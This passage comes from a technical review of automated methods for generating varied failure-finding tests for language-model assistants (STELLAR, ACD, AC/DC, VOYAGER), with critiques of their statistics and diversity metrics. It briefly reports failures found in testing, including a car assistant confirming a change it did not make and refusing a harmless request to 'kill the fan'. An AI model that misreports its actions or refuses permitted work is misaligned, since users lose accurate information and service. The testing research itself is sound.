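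The judge also makes mistakes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are right with the share of failures it catches, was 0.96 for car control, 0.79 for safety and 0.71 for navigation. A search that favours low scores will also favour inputs that the judge wrongly scores low. Some of the lead over random sampling may therefore be false alarms.

### Fewer failures, spread more widely

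STELLAR found the most failures on four of the systems. The table gives the average number per run, averaged again over each system's models.

| System | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQA | 207 | 115 | 120 | 77 |
| NaviQA-I | 136 | 89 | 91 | 50 |
| NaviQA-II | 196 | 143 | 147 | 125 |
| CarQA-I | 90 | 56 | 50 | 25 |

Diversification reduced the number of failures found on these systems by between 25% and 45%. With GPT-4o on SafeQA, STELLAR found 216 failures, STELLAR-D 96, STELLAR-DS 114 and random sampling 77.

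On CarQA-II, diversified search had little or no advantage over random sampling. With GPT-5, STELLAR-D found 31 failures, STELLAR-DS 29 and random sampling 32. But STELLAR-D found more failures than random sampling in 17 of the 18 configurations overall, and STELLAR-DS did so in 16. In car control, T-wise beat both diversified variants in four of six configurations.

To measure variety, Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from every method, embedded each input together with the system's response, and grouped similar failures into clusters. A method's coverage is the percentage of clusters that contain at least one of its failures. A method with more failures has more chances to reach a cluster, so the researchers compared samples of equal size. For each run, the sample size was the smallest number of failures any method found. They drew 20 samples from each method's failures and averaged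 the results.

| System | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | T-wise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQA | 50% | 60% | 58% | 61% | 65% |
| NaviQA-I | 75% | 84% | 86% | 85% | 82% |
| NaviQA-II | 94% | 98% | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| CarQA-I | 47% | 47% | 50% | 28% | 54% |
| CarQA-II | 95% | 96% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Average | 72% | 77% | 78% | 73% | 78% |

STELLAR-DS had higher coverage than STELLAR in 17 of the 18 configurations and tied in the other, but the paper reports no significance test for coverage. The two diversified variants are too close in average coverage to say which is better.

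STELLAR-DS had higher coverage than random sampling in eight configurations, lower in seven and equal in three. Five of the seven lower results were on SafeQA. The averages in the table give each system equal weight. If each of the 18 configurations is weighted equally instead, random sampling has a slightly higher average, at 76%, compared with about 75% for STELLAR-DS, 74% for STELLAR-D and 68% for STELLAR.

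The second measure of variety is entropy, which shows how evenly the failures fall across the clusters. If p_i is the share of a method's sampled failures in cluster i, and there are k clusters, normalized entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i / log₂ k.

The measure is 0 when all failures are in one cluster and 1 when every cluster has the same number of failures. The averages were 85% for STELLAR, 88% for STELLAR-D, and 89% for both STELLAR-DS and random sampling.

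The trade-off between the number of failures and their variety is sharpest on SafeQA with GPT-OSS-120B. STELLAR found 155 failures, but samples of them covered only 25% of the clusters. STELLAR-DS found 39 with 42% coverage, and random sampling found 21 with 54% coverage. A tester who wants many examples of a weakness would choose STELLAR here, while one who wants a varied sample could use random sampling, which needs no embeddings.

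Diversifying the search is not always worthwhile. On CarQA-I, STELLAR-D found 38% fewer failures than STELLAR, with the same coverage and slightly lower entropy. The case for diversification is strongest on the two navigation systems, where STELLAR-DS had higher coverage and found more failures than random sampling.

### Significance claims that do not match the numbers

For SafeQA, the paper states that STELLAR and the diversified variants did not differ significantly in the number of failures, but its own table contradicts this for GPT-4o. STELLAR averaged 216.17 failures with a spread of 17.07, and STELLAR-DS averaged 114.35 with a spread of 14.44. If the spreads are standard deviations, no run in a set of six can be more than about 2.24 standard deviations from the set's average. STELLAR's worst run must therefore have found at least 178 failures, while STELLAR-DS's best run found at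 most 147 and STELLAR-D's best run at most 117.

Every STELLAR run therefore found more failures than every diversified run. The team used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the runs and gives p = 0.002 when two groups of six do not overlap, so the reduction in failures on this task is unlikely to be due to chance.

In the text, all three guided methods are also reported to have significantly higher failure rates than the unguided ones on CarQA-II with GPT-4o. This does not hold for failure counts, since STELLAR-DS averaged 278 and random sampling 281. It could still hold for failures per test, because methods can complete different numbers of tests in two hours.

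Diversified search detects fewer failures than undiversified search, as the paper's abstract states, but the conclusion wrongly describes the two as comparable in failure detection.

### Which component made the difference

STELLAR and STELLAR-D both remove duplicates above 0.8 similarity, and STELLAR-D adds an archive reward and repopulation. Because both searches use the same filter, comparing them doesn't show what the filter achieves. Estimating its effect would require a run without it, which the paper doesn't include.

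The results show that this filter was not enough to spread the failures out. Sorokin and colleagues also excluded duplicates from the failure counts, so STELLAR's 216 failures with GPT-4o are not just rewordings of a few requests, at least by the encoder's standard. In samples of equal size, STELLAR's failures still covered only 58% of the clusters, compared with 76% for random sampling. A search can keep the similarity of every pair of tests below the threshold and still draw most of its tests from one part of the space.

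The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the archive reward from that of repopulation. Repopulation adds random tests to the search, and random sampling alone had an average coverage of 78%. Mixing random tests into STELLAR could therefore raise its coverage and lower its failure count even without a reward for distance. The SafeQA results are consistent with this, since both diversified variants fall between STELLAR and random sampling on both measures. On the navigation systems, the variants have higher coverage than either, which is harder to explain by mixing, although two methods that find failures in different places can cover more together than either does alone. Testing a version with repopulation but no archive reward would separate the two effects.

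Comparing STELLAR-D with STELLAR-DS isolates the effect of choosing replacements greedily. The effect was small and uneven, with coverage rising by three points on CarQA-I and falling by two on SafeQA.

### What equal-sized samples leave out

Comparing equal-sized samples shows which method's failures are more varied when a developer looks at the same number from each, but not how many clusters each method reached in its full two hours.

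The two can differ. Suppose there are ten clusters. One method finds 200 failures, with 155 in one cluster and five in each of the others, so it reaches all ten. A second method finds 40, with five in each of eight clusters. A random sample of 40 from the first method's failures reaches about 7.1 clusters on average, so the first method scores 71% and the second 80%, even though the first found more kinds of failure.

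Comparing equal-sized samples could understate STELLAR's coverage. With GPT-4o on SafeQA, such a sample leaves out at least about two-thirds of STELLAR's failures but very few of those found by random sampling. The paper doesn't report coverage for the full sets, so we don't know whether STELLAR's 216 failures covered more clusters than the 96 or 114 failures found by the diversified variants.

Sorokin and colleagues described no equal-sized sampling in the earlier STELLAR experiments, where STELLAR and random sampling each covered 93% of the clusters with GPT-4o on the safety task. In the later experiments, STELLAR covered 58% and random sampling covered 76%. The earlier experiments also used a different clustering method and grouped only inputs, so the change can't be attributed to equal-sized sampling alone. But whether undiversified search looks narrow depends on how one measures coverage.

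Equal-sized samples also make the percentages hard to compare between systems. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on CarQA-I, random sampling found about 16 failures per run, which can fall into at most 16 clusters. This may partly explain why coverage there is below 50% for every method.

*DreamTest* (2026), which tests agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), instead counts how many distinct failure behaviours each method discovers in the same number of simulator runs. This count is more useful to a team that has two hours and wants to know which method will find the most kinds of failure.

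### Clusters and kinds of failure

The clusters are a rough proxy for kinds of failure. They come from the same encoder as the filter, but the measure is not fully circular because these embeddings also include the responses, and so reflect some of what the system did. Since each embedding covers both the request and the response, two failures can land in different clusters because the requests differ, even if the system went wrong in the same way.

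The encoder also ignores text beyond a certain length. In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, luciancap001 points out that the encoder's documentation gives a default limit of 256 word pieces, while another setting allows 512. Car assistants reply in a sentence or two, but a chatbot that complies with a harmful request may write several paragraphs, and the end of such an answer might not affect which cluster it is put in.

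*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023), the source of the coverage and entropy measures, clustered failing test set-ups separately from the paths that the simulated vehicle or robot took. In a driving task, one search method found 42 failures on average. Their set-ups had an entropy of 98%, close to a perfectly even spread, but the car's paths had an entropy of only 13%, so varied set-ups mostly led to similar failures. Sorokin and colleagues' combined embedding would not reveal such a difference between the variety of inputs and the variety of behaviour.

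A human check by Sorokin and colleagues suggests how the clusters relate to kinds of failure. They took the failures of CarQA-II with GPT-5, had a language model summarize them, and clustered them again with the summaries included. A BMW expert with seven years of experience reviewed 20 tests per cluster and recommended merging some clusters, which left six types:

- The assistant carries out only part of a request.
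- It leaves something off when the user wanted it on.
- It asks an unnecessary question before acting.
- It changes something the user did not mention.
- It confirms a change that it did not make.
- It refuses a harmless request.

The expert considered all six failure types realistic. Because clusters had to be merged, a higher share of clusters does not necessarily mean more types of failure. The paper does not report which method found which types, so it can't show whether diversified search found any type that STELLAR missed.

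In the refusal example, a user asked the assistant to turn off a reading light, shut down the climate control and "kill the fan", and it replied that it could not answer. Sorokin and colleagues suspect that the model mistook "kill" for malicious language. This is close to an edge case, since the request was ordinary apart from the slang. STELLAR-D can reach such cases because slang is one of its features. A filter that treats a slangy request as a copy of its plain version would remove these tests.

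The earlier STELLAR paper did compare failure types by method. It grouped failures of BMW's navigation system into nine types, based on the system's answers. An expert had not previously seen two of them in testing: a damaged sentence that made the system misread a place name, and technical output that users should never see. STELLAR accounted for between 48% and 91% of the failures of each type, so the random and combinatorial methods together had also found all nine. At that level of detail, the methods differed in how many failures they found, not in how many types.

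A competition organized by two of the same researchers offers a measure of variety that needs no encoder. In *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026*, Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini (2026) had four tools write questions for assistants that answer from a car manual. The goal was to make the assistant leave out a safety warning. A novelty filter, again using all-MiniLM-L6-v2, discarded any question with a similarity above 0.95 to an earlier one. Every tool's questions went through this filter, so the results do not show its effect. Because each warning in the manual is a separate item, the organizers could count how many different warnings the assistant had ignored, as well as how many clusters of failing questions each tool had reached.

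Which method was more thorough depends on the count used. Averaged over the eight combinations of assistant, manual and model, the winning tool, ATLAS, exposed 54% of the warnings and a random baseline 41%. In cluster coverage, the random baseline was slightly ahead, with 85% against 83%. ATLAS prioritizes warnings based on what it has already explored, so it seeks variety in the things that can go wrong rather than in the wording of the questions. This requires a list of things that can go wrong, which a car manual provides but most systems under test do not.

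## Automated Capability Discovery: a language model judges novelty among nearest neighbours

Automated Capability Discovery (ACD) uses embeddings only to find the earlier tests most similar to a candidate. A language model then judges whether the candidate is new enough to keep. DRAFT and STELLAR-D instead reject a candidate when its similarity score crosses a fixed threshold.

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) built ACD, described in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, because people who write tests by hand miss abilities and failures they didn't think to look for. One model, the scientist, generates tests for another, the subject, which is the system under test. The same model can serve as both.

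### From proposal to archive

Each candidate is a short Python program, called a task family, that contains two related tasks, instructions for the subject and a function that marks each answer right or wrong. If code can't check the answer, as with a short story, the function calls GPT-4o to mark it. The archive starts with trivial families, such as one in which the subject must repeat "Hello, world!"

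Each generation of the search then goes as follows.

1. The scientist reads a selection of archived tasks and writes a new family.
2. It tries the family on the subject, reads the result and revises the code, for up to five rounds. This catches errors and lets it adjust the difficulty.
3. The encoder text-embedding-3-small embeds a summary of the family, and the program retrieves the five nearest families in the archive.
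4. GPT-4o compares the new family with those five, reasons briefly and answers yes or no to whether it is "interestingly new".
5. If the answer is yes, the subject attempts the tasks five times, with a 60% success threshold, and the family enters the archive along with the result.

GPT-4o makes the decision in step 4 even when another model is the scientist, which keeps the standard the same across experiments.

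The idea of such a judge comes from *OMNI* (2023), which used a language model to pick interesting tasks for a learning program to practise. The program learned about as well as it did with a hand-made list of interesting tasks. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) retrieved similar archived tasks before asking the model, on the grounds that a whole archive would not fit in a prompt and that models are often better at recognizing good ideas than producing them. *OMNI*'s result is only mildly reassuring for ACD, because it came from small simulated worlds where the designers could list the interesting tasks in advance.

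### What goes into the embedding

The summary that ACD embeds has six fields:

- the family's name
- a description of the task
- the capability it measures
- its estimated difficulty for a person, from 1 to 5
- an example instruction
- whether the subject succeeded

The last field adds some of the subject's behaviour to the comparison, which DRAFT's filter does not do. Two families with nearly the same text can differ in this field if the subject solved one and failed the other.

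One word at the end of a long summary probably changes the embedding very little. The subject model's result may matter more to the judge's decision, because the judge's prompt lists it as a factor, along with subject area, difficulty and capabilities measured. The judge can therefore keep a variant of a solved task because the subject model unexpectedly fails it. Lu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

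A single yes or no also records little about behaviour. In one task, GPT-4o had to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, and it answered 10 instead of 12. In another, it had to make three changes to a sentence and left out the last one. These are different kinds of mistake, but the field has the same value for both. The program can fill in the field only after the subject has attempted the task, so ACD, like novelty search, has to run every candidate before judging it.

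### What GPT-4o found when it tested itself

In the main experiment, GPT-4o was the scientist, subject and judge. Over 5,000 generations, it added 1,330 families to the archive, an acceptance rate of 27%. This rate fell gradually to about 20% by the end. The run cost about $450, or roughly 10 cents per generation and 34 cents per accepted family.

The judge's true acceptance rate may be higher than 27%, because the program also discards families that the scientist never marks as finished. These may account for some of the 3,670 unsuccessful generations.

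Lu and colleagues grouped the accepted families into 25 clusters, including legal drafting, recipes, musical notation and spatial navigation. GPT-4o solved every family in the legal cluster and did worst on advanced mathematics (55% solved) and puzzles (70%).

Two further experiments changed one of the models. The table's last column adds up the results Lu and colleagues give for each cluster.

| Scientist | Subject | Families accepted | Share of generations | Clusters | Families the subject failed |
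|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 27% | 25 | 11% |
| GPT-4o | Llama3-8B | 1,395 | 28% | 27 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 57% | 46 | 10% |

The number of clusters is a weak measure of variety. The clustering method reduces the embeddings to two dimensions and requires at least 16 families per cluster, so a larger archive can form more clusters only because it is larger. The clusters also group similar tasks, not similar failures.

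Lu and colleagues used an online survey service to hire people with chatbot experience to check the quality of the tasks. They considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their judgements of whether GPT-4o had answered correctly largely agreed with the automated scores (F1 of 0.86), though the scores were slightly too generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks. Lu and colleagues did not ask them whether a task was new compared with the rest of the archive, so the 92.2% figure does not measure how well the novelty judge works.

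### Whether repeated runs agree

Lu and colleagues also ran GPT-4o against itself three times with different random seeds, for 500 generations each. When they plotted the accepted families from all three runs on one map, the runs covered roughly the same areas. They concluded that ACD produces a stable "capability signature" of the subject.

The evidence for this is weak, because Automated Capability Discovery compares the runs by eye and gives no measure of overlap. Two runs could also cover the same topics on such a map and still expose different failures.

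Agreement between runs may also reflect the topics the scientist tends to generate more than the subject's abilities. When Lu and colleagues replaced the subject with Llama3-8B and kept GPT-4o as scientist, the topics remained much the same. They changed a great deal when Claude became the scientist and the original subject was kept, with many tasks about invented languages, synaesthesia and quantum-inspired biology. The topics therefore seem to depend more on the scientist, although the pattern of successes and failures does depend on the subject. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists.

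### What a judge adds to a similarity score

A cosine cutoff can't distinguish a trivial change of wording from an important one, such as the change from CONFIRMED to PENDING in the acceptance tests described earlier. A language model judge can keep both tests because the difference in state matters. It can also reject a puzzle that requires the same reasoning as an earlier one, even if the two are worded differently and their similarity score is low.

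The second advantage depends on retrieval. The judge compares the new puzzle with only five neighbours, so it can't identify a copy if the original isn't among them. Retrieval still requires less of the encoder than a cutoff does, because the encoder only has to rank the original among the five nearest. That ranking stays the same if a uniform writing style raises every score by the same amount.

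In exchange, the tester gives up a precise, repeatable rule. Cosine similarity is always the same for the same two embeddings. ACD samples its models at a temperature of 0.7, and if that setting applies to the judge too, the same candidate could pass once and fail the next time. If the judge accepts too many candidates, the tester has to rewrite its prompt because there is no threshold to adjust. Developers can read the judge's written reasoning, but it may sound plausible even when the decision is wrong.

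The judge also needs one call per candidate. This adds little to the calls ACD has already made to write the task, revise it and try it on the subject. But a one-sentence query like DRAFT's takes a single call to write, so adding a judge would double the number of calls.

### What continued acceptance means

Lu and colleagues take the 20% acceptance rate after 5,000 generations as a sign that ACD had not yet uncovered all of GPT-4o's capabilities. A lenient judge would produce the same figure. Let p be the share of candidates that are really new, a the chance that the judge accepts a new one, and b the chance that it accepts a repeat. Then

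acceptance rate = pa + (1 − p)b.

An acceptance rate of 20% could mean that the judge makes no mistakes and a fifth of the candidates are new. It could also mean that nothing new is left and the judge wrongly accepts a fifth of the repeats, in which case the rate will stay at 20% however long the search runs. To tell these two cases apart, people would have to label a sample of late candidates, both accepted and rejected.

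The experiment with Claude gives some reason to suspect that GPT-4o judges novelty too leniently. GPT-4o accepted 57% of Claude's generations, about twice the share it accepted of its own. Nine of the 46 resulting clusters, containing 633 families, have "quantum" in their labels, including quantum-inspired linguistics, music and storytelling. A judge that sees only five neighbours may judge each new pairing novel even when the archive as a whole has become repetitive. However, GPT-4o failed about the same share of Claude's tasks as of its own, so the additional tasks were not especially easy, though it is unknown whether they exposed new kinds of failure.

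Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, adapted ACD's filter for AC/DC, a system that merges existing language models into new ones and selects those that solve different tasks. A scientist model writes the tasks, and a judge compares each one with its three nearest neighbours. AC/DC embeds a summary of each task that leaves out whether the subject model succeeded, presumably because many models attempt each task and there is no single result to record.

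Dai and colleagues tracked the archive's variety using the Vendi score. The score rose more and more slowly, while the judge kept accepting tasks at about the earlier rate, including 71 in generation 45 alone. They attribute this to embeddings missing differences in meaning that the judge detects, but it is equally possible that the judge accepts tasks that hardly differ.

### Removing the filter

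Lu and colleagues do not report results for ACD without the judge or with a cosine cutoff in its place. Their figures therefore describe the whole system's output and do not isolate the filter's contribution.

AC/DC does have such an ablation. Dai and colleagues removed the novelty filter, let the system evolve its models, and picked a small group of them to answer standard benchmark questions. They measured coverage, the share of questions that at least one model in the group gets right. With groups of three, coverage fell from 60.82% to 60.32% without the filter, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). With groups of eight, it fell from 69.00% to 68.63% (p = 0.02).

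Even the second result, a drop of 0.37 points in the average over seven benchmarks, could easily be due to chance. The significance test accounts for differences between benchmarks but not between runs. When Dai and colleagues ran the full system twice with a related family of models and groups of eight, the scores on a typical benchmark had a standard deviation of nearly one point.

Their coverage also measures the resulting models rather than the tests. A broader set of tasks could help select models with different strengths, but the measure doesn't count how many behaviours or edge cases the tasks reached. The ablation removed retrieval and the judge together, so it can't show whether the judge is better than a plain similarity cutoff. ShinkaEvolve, discussed in a later section, comes closer to answering that question by adding a judge to a similarity check.

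### Do model judges agree with people about novelty?

Neither team compared its judge's decisions with human judgments. Dai and colleagues did have three experts review 45 accepted tasks, without telling them which were synthetic. The experts rated 69% of the accepted tasks as unlike standard benchmarks, compared with 10% of tasks taken from those benchmarks. But a task can be unlike any benchmark and still repeat another task in the archive, and the experts saw none of the rejected tasks.

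Lu and colleagues came closest to a test when they asked a model to predict which results people would find surprising, so that they could pick out the most surprising ones automatically. The model's choices often differed from their own. It flagged trivial successes and missed failures that they thought remarkable. Survey participants were not much help either, since they marked about 37% of tasks as surprising. Lu and colleagues eventually chose the examples by hand.

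Researchers use a similar design to judge scientific work, with mixed evidence on how well it works. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) lists RAG-Novelty, a separate judging tool that retrieves ten papers and rates a published paper's novelty from 1 to 10. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), models gave high novelty scores to research questions written by other models, but a check with human experts revealed a strong gap between the models' judgments and the experts'. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026), a model giving yes-or-no verdicts on 98 research ideas agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. The test slightly favours the model, because the model was compared with the experts' combined score, while the experts were compared in pairs.

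The results are worse for fiction. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found no statistically significant correlation between model and human ratings of novelty for human-written stories. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found that a model judge rated too many solutions to practical problems as unconventional but most story plots as unoriginal. If novelty judges for test tasks behave similarly, the same prompt could produce lenient judgments on some subjects and strict ones on others, which would fill the archive unevenly.

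Embeddings are not necessarily worse than a language-model judge at identifying novelty. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) scored answers by their distance from a model's training text, and one person agreed with the scores on which of two answers was more novel in 83% of 149 pairs. This is weak evidence about archives of tests, because it comes from one labeller and uses a different definition of novelty.

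*A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared ratings of mathematics problems and found that models' judgements of which were interesting broadly matched people's. But the models' ratings of interest usually correlated highly with their ratings of difficulty, while people's correlated only moderately. ACD's judge is asked to consider both novelty and difficulty, so it may reject easy tasks as uninteresting. That would be particularly harmful in testing, because some of the most revealing failures Lu and colleagues found were on easy tasks, such as the three-step sum that GPT-4o got wrong.

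## VOYAGER: measuring what a candidate adds to the whole set

VOYAGER measures how much a candidate adds to a group of earlier examples taken together, whereas DRAFT and STELLAR-D compare a candidate with earlier inputs one pair at a time. Amballa and colleagues at Samsung Research America designed VOYAGER to produce varied datasets for evaluating and training other models, and presented it in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on language processing. Unusually, VOYAGER also responds to rejections by rewriting the prompt that led to them.

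### Variety as volume

VOYAGER measures the variety of a set with a determinant, a single number computed from a square table. The table lists how similar each example is to every other, with 1s on the diagonal because each example is identical to itself. For two examples with similarity s, the determinant is

1 − s².

This equals 1 if the examples have nothing in common and 0 if they are identical. With cosine similarity, it is also a squared area. If one draws the two embeddings as arrows of length 1, they form two sides of a parallelogram. Perpendicular arrows give a square with an area of 1, and the shape flattens as one arrow turns towards the other. Three arrows form the edges of a slanted box, whose squared volume is

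1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c²,

where a, b and c are the three pairwise similarities. The same idea extends to larger sets in more dimensions.

A determinantal point process draws varied subsets at random by giving each subset a probability proportional to its determinant. Suppose a tester wants to pick two of three queries. Two are about refunds and have a similarity of 0.9, while the third is about opening hours and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others. The refund pair has a determinant of 0.19, and each mixed pair has 0.99. The process therefore picks the refund pair only 9% of the time, compared with 33% if every pair were equally likely. *Determinantal Point Processes for Machine Learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) explains that these processes come from quantum physics, where they precisely describe certain particles that repel one another.

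### A candidate at 45 degrees

VOYAGER keeps a small set of accepted examples, called anchors. For each candidate it computes

gain = det(anchors and candidate) / det(anchors)

and accepts the candidate if the gain is at least τ. Here τ is the smallest acceptable gain, whereas in the basic loop it was the largest acceptable similarity.

Suppose two anchors lie at 0 and 90 degrees and a candidate lies at 45 degrees, all with length 1. The candidate's cosine similarity to each anchor is 0.71, so a nearest-neighbour filter with a threshold of 0.8 accepts it. The anchors' similarity to each other is 0, so the determinant of the similarity matrix for all three vectors is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The vectors lie in one plane and enclose no volume, so the gain is 0 and the volume rule rejects the candidate.

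The volume rule includes a nearest-neighbour rule. If a candidate has similarity s to any anchor, its gain can't exceed 1 − s². With τ = 0.36, the rule therefore rejects any candidate whose similarity to a single anchor is above 0.8. It also rejects candidates that resemble a mixture of several anchors without being close to any one of them.

VOYAGER applies this principle less strictly than the example suggests because it uses a weighted similarity score instead of plain cosine similarity. The score is 70% a radial basis function, which shrinks as the distance between two embeddings grows, and 30% the Jaccard similarity of the texts' words. One common form of the function is exp(−d²), where d is the distance. If we use that form and ignore the words, the candidate at 45 degrees has a gain of about 0.45 instead of 0, which is still less than the 0.69 it would have with only one of the anchors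 present.

### When the volume rule helps and when it hurts

The volume rule is better than a cosine threshold at limiting clusters of similar queries. If a generator's queries all have a similarity of 0.7 to one another, a cosine threshold of 0.8 accepts every one of them, however many there are. Under the volume rule, the gain from another such query is 0.51 with one anchor, 0.37 with four and 0.355 with five, so with τ = 0.36 the rule starts rejecting them once there are five anchors. STELLAR's duplicate filter missed this kind of clustering.

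However, the rule can discard tests that combine familiar requests. Suppose the anchors include "cancel my second order" and "change my delivery address", and a candidate asks for both. If the encoder places the candidate between those two anchors, the candidate adds little volume. Yet software may handle each request correctly on its own and fail when they arrive together. BMW's car assistant, for example, sometimes carried out only part of a request, and triggering that failure requires a request with several parts.

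Whether the combined request is redundant depends on the purpose of the dataset. Dropping it matters little if the goal is a broad sample of topics, but may remove a needed test if the goal is to find interactions between features. A nearest-neighbour rule or a method that deliberately covers combinations would suit the second goal better.

### One round of VOYAGER

In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini wrote datasets of 500 examples. VOYAGER starts with one prompt, such as "Generate a poem", and later works with up to three at a time. It processes each prompt as follows.

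1. The generator writes ten candidates.
2. VOYAGER computes each candidate's gain in turn. A candidate that passes joins both the dataset and the anchors at once, so later candidates in the same batch must differ from it too.
3. If VOYAGER rejected any of the ten, a language model criticizes the prompt and then writes new versions of it.
4. A draw from a determinantal point process cuts the anchors back to ten.

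Once every current prompt has had its turn, another such draw picks up to three of the new prompts for the next round.

Because VOYAGER keeps only ten anchors, checking a candidate doesn't take more computation as the dataset grows. But at least 490 of the final 500 examples are no longer anchors, and VOYAGER would not detect a candidate that copied one of them. The draw favours anchors that are spread out, which reduces the risk, but ten examples can't represent the whole dataset. A developer could easily add an ordinary duplicate check against all the examples.

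Amballa and colleagues recommend setting τ from the generator's output. The developer collects 100 answers to the original prompt, selects ten varied ones, and multiplies their determinant by a constant, keeping the result within fixed limits. VOYAGER then gradually lowers τ to speed up the run, which makes the filter more lenient. Amballa and colleagues did not tune this setting.

The recommended starting value is hard to interpret because a determinant of ten examples is much smaller than a typical gain. The determinant is the product of the gains from adding the ten examples one by one. The first gain is 1, and if the other nine are each 0.5, the determinant is about 0.002. Unless the constant is large, the lower limit probably determines τ.

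### Rewriting the prompt after a rejection

DRAFT has its generator reflect on a rejected query and write another. VOYAGER instead discards the rejected examples and tries to fix the prompt using textual gradients, a two-step procedure from earlier work on prompt optimization.

The first call gives a model the current prompt, the rejected examples and the existing samples. It asks the model to explain what in the prompt caused the low diversity, how to change it, and which linguistic patterns or constraints to add or remove. The second call turns each suggestion into a new prompt, which must stay relevant to the original task because changes made only for variety might turn a prompt for mathematics questions into a prompt for something else.

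The instructions for the second call require "positive language (what to generate, not what to avoid)". This may help the generator avoid the fixation on earlier ideas that Deng and colleagues described, because the critic reads the earlier examples but the generator receives only the rewritten prompt.

The published algorithm replaces every prompt after one batch, but it creates new versions of a prompt only after rejecting a candidate. It therefore doesn't specify what follows a prompt whose ten candidates all pass, even though such prompts are the most productive. Anyone implementing the method has to decide whether to keep them.

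### The Vendi score

Amballa and colleagues measure variety mainly with the Vendi score, the effective number of distinct items. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, define it using the same kind of similarity table as the determinant. They divide every entry by n, the number of items, and find the table's eigenvalues, numbers that describe how the variation is spread over independent directions. These add up to 1, and the score is

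VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ),

where λᵢ are the eigenvalues. The score is n if the items have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Two items with a similarity of 0.7 score 1.53. A set with a score of 15 is as varied as 15 completely dissimilar items.

The Vendi score can fall when a set grows. The two perpendicular anchors score 2, and adding the candidate at 45 degrees lowers this to 1.89 because the variation is less evenly spread. A tester who added the combined request about the order and the address would cover at least as many behaviours as before, but the score could go down.

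Rare items also add very little to the Vendi score. If 499 of 500 queries are identical and one is completely different, the score is about 1.01, even though that one query might be the edge case that breaks the system under test. A high score is therefore evidence of broad variety in the text, but a poor guide to whether the set includes a few unusual and important inputs.

### Results against other methods

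The comparison included several simpler methods. One prompted the generator for diverse output, and another included its earlier output in the prompt. The topics-first method prompted it for ten topics and then for one example on each. Subset selection generated a large pool at high temperature and drew 500 examples from it with a determinantal point process. The table gives the Vendi scores for five of the six tasks, with the number of model calls in the last row.

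| Task | Plain prompt | Told to be diverse | Shown its history | Subset selection | Topics first | VOYAGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about politics | 4.59 | 3.30 | 4.24 | 4.85 | 8.45 | 15.04 |
| Poems | 3.00 | 2.76 | 2.30 | 3.08 | 5.68 | 7.31 |
| Film plots | 4.00 | 5.28 | 4.28 | 4.57 | 7.66 | 8.30 |
| Mathematics questions | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.13 | 3.48 | 8.72 | 18.78 |
| Logic puzzles | 3.31 | 2.83 | 3.98 | 4.25 | 7.02 | 13.26 |
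| Model calls | 50 | 50 | 50 | 500 | 550 | 393–695 |

VOYAGER scored highest on every task in the table. Its lead over the next-best method, topics-first, was 115% for mathematics questions but only 8% for film plots. It made fewer calls than the topics-first method for conversations (426), mathematics questions (399) and puzzles (393), but more for poems (615) and film plots (695). A developer who wants film plots might reasonably choose the simpler topics-first method.

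The number of calls also gives a rough estimate of the acceptance rate. Amballa and colleagues estimate that a run needs 3 × 500 / (10 × the acceptance rate) calls, because each batch of ten takes one call to write and two to improve the prompt. By this formula, VOYAGER accepted about 38% of the logic puzzles, 35% of the conversations and 22% of the film plots.

The added variety did not seem to reduce quality much. A jury of three OpenAI models rated VOYAGER's poems and conversations higher than the plain prompt's. Its mathematics questions averaged 14.77 out of 15, compared with 14.99 for the plain prompt, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.92 instead of 0.12. A few were probably unclear, off topic or at the wrong level for the pupils.

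These diversity scores favour VOYAGER, because they are close to what it optimizes. The determinant is the product of the similarity table's eigenvalues, and the Vendi score measures how evenly the same kind of eigenvalues are spread. Amballa and colleagues make the link explicit by deriving the approximation

VS ≈ n² D^(1/n) / C,

where D is the determinant and C is the sum of the table's diagonal. The approximation assumes nearly equal eigenvalues, which would mean a score near 500 for these datasets. The real scores are below 20, so the formula explains why they chose the determinant better than it predicts the results. Their other two measures, average cosine distance and average Jaccard distance, also resemble the two parts of VOYAGER's similarity score.

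### What produced the variety

Subset selection had the same advantage, since it also favours sets with a large determinant, but it did little better than the plain prompt. At ten examples per call, its 500 calls would have produced about 5,000 conversations. Choosing 500 of them for variety raised the score only from 4.59 to 4.85, evidently because the pool contained little variety.

This result matters for any novelty filter because a filter can only choose among the candidates the generator writes. If nearly all of them are alike, a stricter filter mostly just rejects more of them. VOYAGER's large gains therefore probably come more from the rewritten prompts than from the acceptance rule. Testing a version that rewrites prompts in response to an ordinary cosine filter would show whether the volume calculation is needed.

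An ablation on sentences about sports tested how VOYAGER chooses among the rewritten prompts. Picking them at random instead of favouring varied ones lowered the Vendi score from 14.28 to 11.85 and raised the number of calls from 252 to 361. Choosing varied prompts helps, but both versions kept the acceptance rule and the rewriting, so the ablation doesn't measure their separate effects. The ablation's scores don't seem comparable with the main results. The full system's 14.28 is below the 15.07 that the topics-first method scored on the same task, although VOYAGER outperformed that method in the main experiment.

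### A test that does not use a diversity score

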